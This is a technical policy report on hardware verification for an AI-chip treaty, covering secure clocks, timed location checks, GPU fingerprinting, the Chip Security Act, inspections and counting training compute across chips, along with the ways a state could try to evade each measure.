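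Nasrullah and Anwar estimate that a cheap quartz clock can drift by several minutes a day, and one with a temperature-controlled crystal by a few seconds. An uncorrected clock that drifts two minutes a day would be about 12 hours wrong after a year. That error may be acceptable for a three-month licence.

Deliberate heating is harder to rule out. Nasrullah and Anwar describe research in which a crystal's frequency changed with the power of a laser aimed at it, and note that an insider could do this without leaving digital traces. The enclosure could contain laser and temperature sensors, but these would also be in the trusted base.

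### Signed time from outside

A module can instead ask a server for the time. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies a protocol for devices that may have no information about the date. The device sends a nonce, and the server returns a signed message that depends on the nonce and gives the time with a margin of error of at least one second. The IESG, which approves internet standards, has approved Roughtime as an experimental protocol.

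The prover can delay the reply, but a cycle counter limits the resulting clock error. Suppose the server signs the time 12:00:00 and the module counts two seconds between sending its request and receiving the reply. The true time on receipt is then between 12:00:00 and 12:00:02, plus or minus the server's margin. If the module rejects any reply that takes more than ten seconds, a delay can set its clock back by at most ten seconds, provided that nobody slows the counter while the module waits.

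To use Roughtime, the module needs a network path, the server's public key and a circuit or program that checks signatures. Roughtime uses Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature that a large quantum computer could break. A module built around hash-based signatures would need a second signature algorithm, unless the treaty used a modified version of Roughtime.

The parties must also agree on who signs the time. An American server could make Chinese licences expire early by signing a future date, and a Chinese server could keep them valid by signing an old one. The module could ask both and report any disagreement. Roughtime lets a client link its requests to different servers so that inconsistent answers become evidence that others can check. A thief who steals a signing key can also backdate documents. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes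 that many witnesses check each batch of timestamps. This is probably too slow for setting precise clocks, but it can expose a date that is hours or days wrong.

The prover could falsify satellite time, which might otherwise avoid the need to choose a signer. The prover would have access to the GPS receiver, and according to Nasrullah and Anwar, someone with that access can remove the antenna and connect a cheap device that generates false signals.

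### Dating messages on arrival

The verifier can also record when each message arrives, which adds nothing to the module. The arrival time shows that a log head existed by then, but the module may have produced it much earlier.

The prover may want its own proof of the date, in case the verifier falsely claims that a report came late. *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (2018) describes a method that would work here. Without involving the module, the prover's computer sends the log head to a Roughtime server as the nonce, and the signed reply proves that the head existed at that time.

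### Measured attacks on secure processors

Experiments on servers show that an owner can distort a processor's time. Intel's SGX protects a program from the computer's operating system, but the program's source of time is outside the protected area. The owner can also pause the program, and *Triad* (2023) points out that the program then cannot measure how long the pause lasted. Triad's solution is a group of protected programs on different machines. After a pause, a program requests the time from the others, and it contacts an outside time server only if none of them can provide it.

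In *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) rebuilt and attacked this system. Each program measures the speed of its processor's counter by asking the time server for some replies at once and others after one second. The researchers delayed the one-second replies by 100 milliseconds. The program therefore counted 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second, a rate of 2.7 days per month. Delaying the immediate replies instead made the clock gain 113 milliseconds every second. Encrypting the messages did not prevent the attack, because an attacker can tell the two kinds of reply apart by their timing.

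The error was so large because the measurement was short. If a module measured its counter over a whole day, a delay of 100 milliseconds would cause an error of about one part in a million. Even without an attack, the clocks in most of the tests drifted by about 110 parts per million, or 9.5 seconds a day. Bettinger and colleagues attribute this drift to short measurements too.

Getting the time from other machines made matters worse in Triad, because a program accepts another's time if it is later than its own. One fast clock therefore pulled the clocks of uncompromised machines forward. Bettinger and colleagues suggest relying on a majority of clocks that agree. *TriHaRd* (2025), a later and more resilient protocol for a similar setting, was tested with cases that included one malicious machine out of three. Under a treaty, however, the prover may own all the machines, so their agreement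 would prove little.

Other existing hardware has similar limits. The owner of a TPM can set its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow, an error of almost ten days in a month. Newer processors can protect the counter of an entire virtual machine, but the trusted base then includes that machine's operating system. A treaty module with its own oscillator and no shared software would avoid several of these attacks, but not heating or power cuts.

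### Why one network tap sends no timestamps

A clock can also help a module leak secrets. In Cankaya's proposed system, network taps send the verifier hashes of a data centre's traffic but no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could contain stolen data.

If a tap dated every hash to the nanosecond, but the prover's clock agreed with the tap's only to within about a millisecond, the prover could not check the last 20 bits of each timestamp. A trojan in the tap could use those bits to send a 256-bit encryption key in 13 timestamps. At 1,000 hashes a second, it could leak 216 megabytes a day.

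The prover and the verifier each timestamp the hashes when they receive them. The optical splitter gives both a copy at practically the same moment, so neither needs the tap's clock.

The tap could still send information by transmitting some hashes slightly early and others slightly late. To prevent this, a device controlled by the prover receives the hashes and sends them on in batches or at random moments. The verifier's equipment gets a copy of the output and can confirm that the device did not change the hashes. This makes the arrival times less precise, but a delay of seconds hardly matters for a monthly rule.

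The prover could use the same trick to get the results of forbidden work out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues consider a gateway that releases outgoing traffic every 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link. By varying the number of packets in each release, the prover could send up to 19 bits at a time, or about 1,900 bits a second. The order of the packets could carry far more data. Cankaya and colleagues propose fixing both the order and the number of packets for each connection, so the prover could signal mainly by opening and closing connections.

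### Saving up an allowance

Leaving out the clock makes a tap safer but can weaken a licence. Petrie and Aarne warn that if a module measures a licence in cycles, an operator could secretly leave the chip idle and save the allowance for later.

Suppose 10,000 chips each receive a licence for 90 days of clock cycles, and the operator stops their clocks the next day. Two months later, the states agree on a stricter rule that each chip must accept with its next licence. Chips in constant use would need a new licence within a month, but the operator could restart the idle chips a year later and run them under the old rule for almost 21.6 million chip-hours in total.

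A real-time clock would prevent operators from stockpiling licences by making each licence expire on a date. In Petrie's simplest design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off, but the operator can still keep unused licences in a file. He suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators ask for attestation that the chip has used its old ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports, which would reveal idle chips. Shorter licences would also reduce how much an operator could stockpile, but they would need to be renewed more often.

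### An hourly heartbeat

Petrie and Aarne mention a scheme in which each chip regularly signals that all is well, and a missing signal triggers an investigation. These signals can also date the log without a clock in the module.

Every hour, Washington sends the module a nonce. The module logs it and returns a signed log head with its cycle count. The treaty allows five minutes for the answer, including any delay the prover adds to prevent leaks.

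Suppose Washington sends one nonce at 09:00 and the next at 10:00, and each answer arrives within the five-minute limit. A log entry between the two nonces must have been made after 09:00, because nobody outside Washington knew the first nonce before then, and before 10:05, because the head that covers the second nonce had arrived by then. The entry's time is uncertain by at most 65 minutes. In general, the uncertainty is the time between nonces plus the longest delay allowed. In this example, one missing heartbeat would raise it to 125 minutes.

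The cycle counts show whether the module's counter ran at its normal speed. At 1 gigahertz, it should advance by about 3.6 trillion an hour, and a much lower figure would mean the counter had slowed or stopped. The five-minute allowance could hide an error of about 8% in one hour, but only about 0.01% over a month. The counts can't reliably narrow down the date of an individual entry, because a prover could slow the counter for half an hour and then speed it up for the next half hour.

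| Rule | Is an hourly heartbeat precise enough? |
|---|---|
| A limit on computation per month | Yes; at most 0.15% of the month is in doubt at each end |
| A three-month wait before one training run can use another's results | Yes |
| A duty to report a failed module within a day | Yes |
| A ban on certain work between 09:00 and 09:30 | No |
| A delay of a few seconds on data entering a chip | No, but a cycle counter in the module can time it |
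| A limit on a chip's distance from a server | No; the verifier has to time the reply with its own clock |

Hourly heartbeats from 100,000 modules would use about 19 gigabytes of data a day, 24 times as much as daily log heads. They would reveal a silent chip within 65 minutes but would not stop it from working. If a module has to refuse work after a certain date without any message from outside, it needs a real-time clock and a battery.

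## Checking where a chip is

Export controls depend on which country a chip is in. A treaty might also require declared chips to stay in data centres that inspectors know about, since a company that moved 1,000 chips to a secret building could take their modules apart there undisturbed. Scher and Thiergart note that a module strong enough to enforce the rules anywhere would make location checks unnecessary, but nobody has built one. A verifier can calculate a chip's maximum distance from a server by timing the chip's replies with the verifier's own clock, so the module doesn't need a clock for this check.

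### Timing a signed reply

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of time *T* gives

distance ≤ ½ × speed of light × *T*

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. In glass fibre, light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 100 km. The lower figure is safe only if the whole route is fibre. A state could build a radio link, whose signals travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so a treaty should probably use 150 km.

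Each landmark limits the chip to a disk on the map, and the chip must be where all the disks overlap. The disks are often much too large because internet routes are indirect and congested. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists several methods that correct for typical delays to get a more precise estimate. These work well for honest owners, but a prover who rents a private fibre line can beat the typical delay, though not the limit set by the speed of light, and make a chip seem nearer to a landmark than it is.

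### What the module needs

The measured time includes the time the module takes to compute its answer, and every millisecond of that adds 150 km to the limit.

| Answer | Time to compute | Added to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC, with a SHA-256 circuit at 100 megahertz | About 2.6 microseconds | 0.4 km |
| ML-DSA signature in software, without side-channel protection | 45 milliseconds | 6,750 km |
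| ML-DSA signature in software, with protection | About 1.07 seconds | 160,000 km |

The HMAC time assumes 256 clock cycles. The ML-DSA times are lowRISC's measurements for OpenTitan. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the slowest signature would make the check useless.

If signing always takes the same time, the landmark can subtract it. The prover can then make the chip seem closer only by getting the module to sign faster than expected, for example by speeding up its clock. If a 45-millisecond signature finished 10% early, the chip could be 675 km further away than it seemed.

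In 1993 Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a way to keep slow cryptography out of the timed exchange. In a version adapted to a treaty module, the module prepares a secret 256-bit string in advance. When the landmark's random challenge arrives, the module combines the two bit by bit and returns the result within nanoseconds. It signs both strings afterwards, so signing can take a second or more without affecting the measurement.

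A server close to the landmark could not give the quick answer because it would not have the secret string. It could get the string early by sending the module a false challenge, but the module would sign that challenge and the landmark would detect the mismatch. The module must never use a string twice, which it can ensure by deriving each one from its key and a monotonic counter. Storing the string and combining it with the challenge would probably add about 2,000 GE.

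The rest of the location check can stay outside the trusted base. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) describes a protocol in which three servers together estimate the delay in each direction, and the device being located only echoes their messages. The device needs no synchronised clock and calculates no delays. Slow software between the module and the network loosens the limit on how far away the chip could be, but it cannot make the chip seem closer.

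The verifier has to trust the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that someone who controls a landmark can falsify the timing directly. Landmarks also have to be close to the chips. A landmark in Seoul, about 950 km from Beijing, could never place a chip in Beijing within a smaller radius than that. The American embassy in Beijing could host a landmark, or the two states could put one inside each data centre. A landmark in the data centre could reduce the radius to a few kilometres if network equipment added only tens of microseconds of delay. It would need its own enclosure and clock, but not access to the AI chip's data.

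If the chip had to change its behaviour according to its location, the landmark would have to send its finding back to the module, which would have to check the landmark's signature and confirm that the finding was recent. IFP, a think tank, proposes giving this job to a guarantee processor, which comes with an interlock, an anti-tamper enclosure and a way to update its firmware. Location checks don't need any of this under a treaty that only requires reports.

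### Relays and stolen keys

Suppose a company secretly moves a chip 1,000 km from a landmark in Beijing and sets up a relay server 10 km from the landmark. The relay forwards the nonce to the chip and returns the signed answer. The signal must still travel 2,000 km, which takes at least 6.7 milliseconds, so the response time cannot show that the chip is nearby. Because a relay can only add delay, it cannot make the chip seem closer to the landmark than the device that produces the answer.

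If the company extracts the chip's key, however, the server in Beijing can answer without contacting the chip. The landmark might then accurately measure a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds to the server and calculate from it that the chip was within 15 km.

The company may not even need the key if the module is a plug-in card. It could leave the card in Beijing and move the AI chip elsewhere, because the check locates only the device that holds the key. A module on the AI chip's own die largely avoids this problem.

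A long delay is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because the prover can slow its replies. The agreement would therefore have to put the burden of proof on the prover by treating any chip that does not answer in time as missing. The prover would then have a reason to provide a fast connection, since a slow one could cause false alarms.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, by small manufacturing differences rather than by a stored key. They point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features, which protect data while a chip processes it, to withstand advanced physical attacks. Someone with an ion beam or a laser microscope might be able to read the keys.

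A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel. In Tee and Happel's test, these processors race to increase a shared counter, and each records the values it gets. The order in which they reach the counter varies slightly between GPUs. A random number called a seed sets how long each processor waits in each round, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The verifier records fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold and later asks for one of them without warning. If the verifier used only one seed, the prover could save the answer and send it again from anywhere.

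Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs with two seeds and ten runs per seed, or 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run matched correctly 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. A treaty might cover 100,000 chips, and at that scale even a 0.1% error rate would produce 100 false results in every round of checks. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that fingerprints survive transport, power cuts and changes in temperature.

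Timing is a bigger problem, because each run of the test takes about 2.9 seconds. The landmark can subtract the expected run time from its measurement, but a prover who made the test run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the test or simulate the chip quickly enough.

The verifier also needs a large stock of recorded fingerprints. An hourly check for five years would use 43,800 seeds, and recording their fingerprints with eight runs per seed would occupy each chip for nearly 12 days. For a weekly check, the recording would take less than two hours.

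With fingerprints, the module doesn't need to hold a key, but the verifier has to keep its unused seeds secret. The verifier also has to record the fingerprints before the prover can interfere, which would require American inspectors at Chinese chip factories. Tee and Happel suggest holding back further tests so that the prover cannot prepare for them. The prover would then have to run unfamiliar code from a rival on its most valuable chips, though it could read the code first.

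*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) combines a different fingerprint with network timing. The program measures how long each small processor in a GPU takes to reach different parts of memory. The resulting map stayed almost unchanged through six hours of heavy use. It also distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but the two were different products with different numbers of processors. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for evidence that such methods can distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

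The location test used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices. Of the 169 devices that reached a rented server with an Nvidia B200 GPU, one reported an impossibly short round-trip time, which was discarded. Measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the data centre that its owner had named, and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The closest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which limits its distance from the server to 79 km over fibre, or 118 km if part of the route could be a radio link.

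The result depends heavily on having a measurement device nearby. In an area with fewer devices, the same method placed an older V100 GPU only to within 270 km. In another test with 30 measurement points, the smallest disk for a server in Sofia had a radius of 3,168 km, so timing alone could not rule out Reykjavik.

Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents another machine from answering in the GPU's place. Their experiment does not show this, because the timed replies came from the server's network port, not the GPU. Mapping the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds and was not part of the timed exchange. A server in the declared data centre could therefore have answered the timing requests and forwarded the fingerprint test to a GPU in another country.

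### Satellite positioning

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes timing as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. GPS also enlarges the trusted base much more, because the module would need a radio receiver and the firmware that turns signals into a position. Satellite signals are weak indoors, so the owner would have to install an antenna, and the prover would control the cable between the antenna and the module.

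A receiver works out its position from small differences in the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If a prover delays some of these signals more than others, the calculated position can move in any direction. This is a major disadvantage compared with a timed round trip, where extra delay can only make the chip seem further away.

Some satellite services, including one from Europe's Galileo system, authenticate their signals to prevent forgery. But a prover could receive real signals at the declared data centre and send them to a chip elsewhere. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests a secure clock near the chip to detect such replays. A live relay over 1,000 km of fibre adds only about 5 milliseconds, so the clock would have to stay accurate to a few milliseconds. An ordinary crystal clock can drift that much within minutes.

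Satellites might be more useful landmarks. A satellite that exchanged timed messages with the chip would not need a site in the rival's territory, but the chip's owner would still have to provide an antenna.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software for monitoring large groups of GPUs, mainly to help data centres keep them working. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the customer installs the program. A smuggler can therefore choose not to install it. The program uses the chip's confidential computing features and estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer this first on its Blackwell chips. The product, Fleet Intelligence, could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately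 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced American chips abroad, but it was not yet law on 5 December 2026. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

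The Chip Security Act might not require changes to the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. The options include timed replies and periodic inspections. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the law does not require kill switches or geofencing (restricting a chip according to its location).

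Avellar and Grunewald expect that manufacturers would add timed replies through a firmware update if Commerce chose that method. Each chip would need a unique secret key in secure storage, a limited connection between that storage and the rest of the chip, and software to communicate with landmarks. They estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year.

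Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into the chips.

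China has a further reason to worry because Nvidia would control both the firmware and the landmarks. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. A treaty would need firmware that both states could examine, and China would need landmarks near American data centres.

### Inspections, seals and chip registers

Inspectors can also check chips' locations in person. This requires no new circuitry in the chip, but it does require a register of each chip's serial number, owner and declared location. Without one, inspectors cannot tell which chips are missing. Timed replies require a register too, because a landmark cannot detect a missing reply from a chip that is not listed.

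Serial numbers are easy to fake. In a 2026 indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. For a stronger check, inspectors could switch on some of the chips and request a signed attestation, so the chips would still need keys to sign it.

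Small diversions are hard to find by sampling. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, checking 300 at random would very probably expose a company that had moved 1,000, but would have only a 26% chance of exposing one that had moved 100. To raise that chance to 95%, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips.

Inspectors also learn little about what happens between visits. If a company moved 1,000 chips the day after a monthly inspection and returned them just before the next, it could secretly use them for about 700,000 chip-hours. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" inspections, since a company that knows the date can prepare for it. Surprise visits would help, but even weekly visits would be far less frequent than hourly timed replies.

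Seals can cover part of the gap. An inspector could seal a rack so that nobody could remove a chip without leaving a trace, though inspectors might not notice the trace until their next visit. But repairs require opening the seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to open a seal more than once a day, and each repair would be a chance to swap a chip. Cameras could watch the repairs, but a prover might replace the video with an AI-generated feed, so inspectors would have to secure the cameras as well.

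Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This could expose a chip that had left the country. It would be much less useful for finding a secret data centre in the same country, because a truck could get the chip to the embassy in time.

Timed replies have a large cost advantage over visits. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team simulated more than 10 million export control scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. The advantage might be smaller under a treaty that already sent inspectors to every large data centre.

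Timed replies cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip cannot reply. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using timed replies for continuous checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. A treaty could apply the same approach to shipments by having inspectors seal each crate and setting a date by which its chips must start replying.

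## Counting compute

With a register of chips and their locations, the US government knows how much computing a Chinese data centre could do, but not how much it has done or for which model. Treaty proposals set limits in different units. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a threshold can be a total number of operations (single additions or multiplications) or a number of operations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, measures training runs in operations. It also has a category for any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which are AI chips that Nvidia released in 2022.

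### What a treaty can count

| Measure | Question it answers | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | How long were the chips running? | The register of chips and a meter on each server |
| Operations | How much arithmetic did the chips do? | Also a counter on each chip, or a reliable way to work out operations from power use |
| Operations behind one model | How much arithmetic went into this model? | Also a device on every path between chips, and a record of all data from outside |

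Chip-hours are the easiest to count. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking them with electricity meters on each server's power supply, and the industry already bills by the chip-hour. But chip-hours are a poor guide to operations. In a 30-day month, 100,000 H100s run for 72 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, they would do 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Real jobs achieve only part of this. Baker and colleagues describe about 50% as common in training, while engineers at Nvidia measured an average of about 20% across a group of Nvidia's own clusters. The same chip-hours could therefore mean 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over a limit of 10²⁶, or 5 × 10²⁵, which is under it.

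Counting operations requires defining which ones count, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory but uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. If the treaty limits the theoretical figure and the modules count the operations the chips perform, a prover could hide another job by attributing its operations to repetition. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a maximum ratio between the two figures. Banning repeated operations would be simpler but would make training much less efficient.

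Even an exact count of each chip's compute does not show which model that compute was used for. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who declares 80% of a data centre's work as serving users when all of it is one training run. Another could declare the stages of a single run as several unrelated runs.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

Petrie and Aarne propose flexHEG, whose two main parts, a secure enclosure and a guarantee processor, sit on or beside each AI chip. The guarantee processor collects measurements from the AI chip, checks them against the agreed rules and signs a certificate with the result. It is programmable because the rules may change. It needs everything an attesting core needs, plus a clock, a random number source, a way to accept updates and enough storage for months of logs. Ideally, it could also recheck the work of one of the 192 small processors in Nvidia's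 Blackwell chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest building on open designs such as OpenTitan, but the result would be far larger than a fixed counter.

All data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the interlock, which can be as simple as a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The AI chip can then remain a black box, so its designer has less to disclose. However, the interlock has to keep up with the chip's data rates. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with nearby chips over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 over PCIe, the connection towards the wider network.

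The network card is the easiest place for an interlock because traffic there is slowest and operators can replace the card. But in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 chips exchange data over NVLink without using a network card. An interlock in the card would have to treat the whole rack as one source and rely on other equipment to count the compute inside it.

### Counting across many chips

Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting the operations behind a model has four steps:

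1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier for itself and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock sends its entire log first. The log lists every source it knows about, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. For a source it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

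The sum of the counts is the number of operations that could have contributed to the data. Sending one running total instead would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | With one running total | With a count for each source |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A has A: 2,000 |
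| B receives the result and does 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B has A: 2,000 and B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has A: 2,000 and B: 1,000, or 3,000 in total |

B's total includes A's original 2,000 operations, so A counts them again when it adds that total to its own. In training, where chips exchange results constantly, this error would soon make the total meaningless. If two chips each did one operation before every exchange, the running total would reach 2,046 after ten exchanges, although the chips had done only 20 operations. Keeping only the highest count for each source avoids this, because each later count from a source already includes its earlier ones.

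The log can overstate the work behind a model because it includes operations from any other job the chip has done since its last restart. The log can also miss work, such as the failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning for training that Petrie and Aarne mention, which a chip may discard without sending.

Long transfers need an extra rule because a chip may keep computing while it sends data, so the count at the front of the transfer may be too low by the end. The interlock can add an allowance to its count in advance and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds that allowance. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer ends. The allowances do not accumulate across transfers, because receivers keep the highest count instead of adding the counts together.

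When data leave the cluster, they carry a signed certificate with the full log. A developer who later combines two datasets can then avoid counting their shared sources twice.

### The size of the log

Each log entry takes 16 bytes for the session identifier, 12 bytes for the count, and one bit to distinguish chips from outside data. A log of a million sources therefore takes about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. That is over 200 times the main memory of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, whose 128 KiB would hold entries for about 4,700 sources. Even a log of 100,000 chips would need 21 times Earl Grey's main memory.

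The interlock could keep the log in the prover's memory and store only a hash of it, as a module can with its record of jobs. It would then have to read and hash entries again whenever they changed. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that some chips could combine a group's counts into one entry. This is safe only if none of the group's results reach the same receiver by another route, because the receiver could no longer detect work it had already counted.

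### Protecting the links

The prover owns the cables between the chips and could alter a log on its way. The interlocks therefore need to authenticate what they send, and encryption would also protect the prover's data from spies. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost by assuming 75 operations for each byte, about 50 for encryption and 25 for authentication. They compare this with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations that an H100 can do per second. For NVLink, the calculation is

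900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 3.4%

| Data path | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3.4% |
| The chip's memory | 3,000 | 11.4% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly includes the memory's speed and would give 11%, but their result of 0.5% is correct. All three figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a dedicated circuit might need less. That circuit would be part of the trusted base, and for NVLink it would have to handle 900 gigabytes a second, nine times as much as leading network cards do.

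Authenticating only some blocks of data, chosen by a secret random schedule, takes less computation. If the receiver checked one block in 100, a prover who altered a single block would have a 99% chance of escaping notice, but one who altered 300 would have only a 5% chance. Smuggling in another cluster's results would mean altering far more than 300 blocks. The interlocks could always authenticate the logs themselves. However, partial authentication leaves the data unencrypted, and Petrie and Aarne warn that it makes the system's security much harder to assess.

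The whole count also depends on every interlock. A prover who falsifies one server's electricity meter hides only that server's work, but a prover who breaks into one interlock could bring in the results of thousands of uncounted chips under a log that lists only one chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a similar attack, in which a few compromised devices carry gradients (the corrections that training makes to a model's weights) between supposedly separate clusters.

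The volume of data might not prevent this. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that the gradients of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, take up 1.3 terabytes and that chips might exchange them every 10 seconds. One compromised network card running at 100 gigabytes a second could carry the gradients in about 13 seconds.

### Where each chip's own count comes from

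The scheme combines the chips' counts but does not produce them. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock has a count of the operations its own chip has done. They suggest getting this count from the chip's performance counters, the code it runs or its power use.

Existing counters are fairly accurate when nobody interferes with them. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) estimates how hard a chip is working by multiplying the share of time its matrix circuits are active by its clock speed as a share of the maximum. If the circuits are active 60% of the time at 80% of full speed, the chip is working at 48% of its peak. In controlled tests, the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding, the extra work a chip does when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into blocks.

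The counters and the developers' software agreed less closely on 608 real training jobs, with a correlation of 0.78. Some of the errors were in the software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54.27% of peak when the counters measured 25.58%, because it used the wrong formula for that type of model. An honest developer can therefore declare more than twice the true number of operations without noticing.

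Pedersen and colleagues' method has two gaps that a dishonest prover could exploit. It does not record the number format, and an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. It also ignores the chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits, although a prover who trained only on those would run at about one-sixteenth of the speed. The more familiar "GPU utilisation" figure would be worse. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this figure measures how long a chip is active, even if the chip is only waiting for data.

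A verifier that relies on performance counters has to trust the AI chip's designer and factory. The US government might accept this for American chips in China, but a Chinese chip's designer may be working with the prover. Users can also reset today's counters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes secure meters that users cannot reset. Each meter would save its count to flash memory about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a last save if the electricity failed.

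Reading the chip's code shows which operations it should do, but the interlock must catch every instruction and the verifier must trust the chip to follow them. The guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare results. This would confirm the declared work but would not reveal extra work whose results are not in the sample.

Measuring power requires the least trust in the chip's circuits. To estimate the operations done, the verifier multiplies the energy used by the number of operations the chip does per unit of energy. But this efficiency changes with the clock speed, number format, memory traffic, temperature and wear. Baker and colleagues think a measurement might give only a list of possible jobs, from which the prover could choose dishonestly. In their example, one server could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another 200 of A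 or 100 of B. The prover declares 100 of each when it really did 200 of each. Baker and colleagues would make the prover declare the most productive combination, so that it gains nothing by understating the work.

### Results disguised as outside data

A prover can also evade the count without tampering with a chip. Suppose a treaty limits each model to 10²⁶ operations. A company could train a model almost to the limit, export the weights, restart the chips and load the weights again as "training data", so the new log starts at zero and leaves out the earlier training. Two clusters could also exceed the limit by training in parallel and exchanging gradients disguised as data. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described this as an open problem, but one that was probably solvable.

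One remedy is an audit. The interlock hashes all data from outside and logs the hash and the amount of data. An auditor later inspects samples, checks that people rather than machines produced them, and signs the matching hash. The two states would need an auditor they both trusted with the company's training data. They would also have to decide how to treat text written by other AI models, since generating it takes operations that the log does not include.

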